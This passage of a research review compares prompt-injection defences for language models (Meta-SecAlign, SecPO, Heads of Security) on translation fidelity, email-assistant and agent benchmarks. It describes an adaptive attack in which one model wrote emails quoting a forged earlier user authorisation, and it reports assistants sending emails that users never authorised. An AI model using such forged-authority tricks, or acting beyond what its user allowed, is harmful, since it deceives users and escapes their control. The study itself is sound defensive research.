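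| Editing | After fidelity training | 0.7% | 16.8% | 80.6% |

On editing, the model dropped less than a third as much text as before and obeyed slightly less often. Of the original 48 configurations, the one that kept the text most often did so in 67.0% of editing cases, but it also obeyed in 59.0%. An 8-billion-parameter model moved well past the earlier frontier after a single pass through fewer than 3,000 pairs, so that frontier was not a limit for this task. This suggests that the earlier training method was the main cause of the loss, rather than missing information or too small a model.

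The result covers one model and one new task, and the inserted questions in the test were of the same kind as those in training. SecFid's questions are also fixed in advance. Meta-SecAlign already fails against most adaptive attacks, and a model that attends more to untrusted text might give an adaptive attacker more ways to influence it. Testing this would require running such attacks on the model before and after the fidelity training.

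SecFid's comparison of defences doesn't include SecPO, the method Chen and colleagues used to resist adaptive attacks, so it doesn't show how much text SecPO models drop. Fidelity training and SecPO might combine well, since SecPO's reference answers could keep the text whenever the task requires it.

### Rewriting a command

A test in *Meta-SecAlign* seems to contradict SecFid. The researchers asked each model to rewrite 804 commands more clearly and concisely. A correct answer rewords the command instead of carrying it out. Another AI model judged that the undefended Llama-3.3-70B got 19.8% right and Meta-SecAlign got 78.9%. *Meta-SecAlign* concludes that the training improves the handling of instruction-like text instead of suppressing it.

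Both findings can be true because the two tests make different mistakes easy. In the rewriting test, the command is the entire text, so a model that dropped it would have nothing to rewrite. The main likely mistake is therefore obeying the command, and training against injections makes that much less common. In SecFid, other material surrounds the inserted sentence, so a model can drop it and still produce a translation that looks complete.

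The results also agree more closely than they appear to from the headline numbers. In SecFid too, Meta-SecAlign kept the inserted text more often than the undefended model did, in 70.1% of cases compared with 57.1%. It learned to stop obeying instructions in the inserted text, which helped it use the text correctly in many cases, but it also learned to skip sentences when it could.

### Emails that ask for something

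A model can keep text in a translation without acting on it, but an email assistant has a harder job because the user wants it to carry out some of the requests in emails. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian studied this with their pairs of business emails, in which the two emails differ by a single clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a revised contract. One version says company rules have already authorised the assistant to send an acknowledgment, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

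When the user asked only for a summary, Meta-SecAlign (SecAlign-70B in the paper) sent far more unauthorised emails than the undefended Llama-3.3-70B. The false claim of authority made little difference to either model.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training either taught the model to resist typical attack wording or assumed simpler situations in which no outside action is ever appropriate. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points to a further explanation. In their own email test, Meta-SecAlign used a tool in about 30% of cases where the user wanted only a summary, often with an invented recipient and message. The system message's description of the email tool seemed to prompt the model to use it. If so, the extra emails are a side effect of narrow training data and made the model neither more secure nor more helpful.

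Separate filters didn't solve the problem. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a program that checks text for injections, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions of each email apart, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A filter that sees only the email also can't determine whether the user asked for a summary or a reply.

#### Reporting an attack

A useful assistant should also warn the user about a suspicious email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave both models 4,300 emails containing human-written injections, and told them to summarise each email and flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, so an ordinary security test would score them equally. But the undefended Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections, while Meta-SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

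#### Using more of the context

Other experiments by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that agents can act on other people's requests more safely without becoming less useful. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained one request the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one they hadn't, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. All three models still carried out the authorised request in nearly all cases.

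A record of earlier requests helped too. In 300 other scenarios, the user allowed someone else to make a certain kind of request, and that person later asked for something the user hadn't allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the improper request in 29.9% of cases, but in 7.0% when the conversation already contained legitimate requests. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 improved less, from 32.2% to 24.2% and from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests.

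Attackers can exploit this reliance on context. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one AI model write emails designed to make an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message. The model revised the emails after each failure. The most common trick was to quote a fake earlier message from the user that authorised the assistant to reply. These emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. If the user had written the quoted message, replying might have been appropriate, so these cases come close to the indistinguishable situations in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. An assistant able to search the user's sent mail could often tell a fake message from a real one.

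### AgentDyn and Heads of Security

AgentDyn tasks, such as replacing a pair of shoes only if its rating is too low, require agents to change their plans based on what they find. If a defence made a model ignore all tool results, the model would do badly on these tasks, even if it still did well on exams.

Defences have so far had mixed effects on AgentDyn scores. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign raised the score by five points and SecPO left it unchanged. Shilov and colleagues found that their own defence, Heads of Security, greatly lowered the score on Llama-3.3-70B.

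Heads of Security changes how the model distributes its attention. A language model contains thousands of components called attention heads, each of which divides its attention among the pieces of text the model has received so far. Normally, a head gives piece j the weight

exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

where sⱼ measures how relevant the piece is to that head. Heads of Security multiplies each exp(s) by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, which depends on the trust label. The weights still add up to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and a planted command, and the gates are 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises to 1/1.1, or 91%.

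Each head has its own gates, so some heads can continue to read untrusted text for its content while others stop taking instructions from it. Training adjusts only the gates, which for Llama-3.3-70B means 46,080 numbers, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues used the same preference pairs and DPO loss as Meta-SecAlign. Their results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
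|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Attack success on AgentDyn | 18.5% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Best adaptive attack on simulated tool calls | 99% | 82% | 1% |

On Llama, the most secure model completed the fewest AgentDyn tasks, which suggests a tradeoff for that model. Turning attention away from tool results may make it harder to revise a plan based on them. But on a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, Heads of Security did about as well on AgentDyn as Meta-SecAlign's method, and both clearly improved on the undefended model's combination of security and utility. The loss on Llama is therefore not a general effect of the defence. Meta-SecAlign's gain on Llama is also hard to interpret, because the same training had already fixed unrelated faults in how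 that model used tools.

#### Instructions the model should follow

Shilov and colleagues also found damage to Meta-SecAlign that its developers' tests had missed. Researchers often put a few solved examples before an exam question to show the model what to do. With five examples from MMLU-Pro, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B answered 56.3% of questions correctly, Heads of Security 54.8%, and Meta-SecAlign only 16.1%. Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

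*Meta-SecAlign* reports 67.6% on the same exam with five examples, almost the same as the undefended model's score. Its developers presented the questions without the usual chat format, which may explain the difference. If so, the losses of about three points or less in their own tests understate the loss in some ordinary uses.

All the text in Shilov and colleagues' version of the exam was trusted, so the model should have followed the instructions it failed to follow. This is another shortcut, like those that position and wording can cause, and better security doesn't require it. Heads of Security learned from the same data, resisted attacks better and lost only 1.5 points. Shilov and colleagues think more varied training data might fix the problem in Meta-SecAlign as well.

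#### Heads that notice attacks

Heads of Security made GPT-OSS-20B worse at reporting injections. On the emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used, the share it flagged fell from 11.0% to 3.1%. Shilov and colleagues traced this to differences between the heads. Most heads had learned to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority had learned to attend more.

When they kept the gates only on that minority and switched off the others, the model flagged 28.2% of injections, about two and a half times as many as the undefended model. It obeyed an injection in 0.32% of cases, compared with 0.86% for the undefended model and 0.37% for the full defence. On these emails, paying closer attention to the untrusted text improved reporting without making the model obey more often. But even the undefended model rarely obeyed these emails, so the test can't show whether this version would withstand the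 adaptive attacks that the full defence resists.
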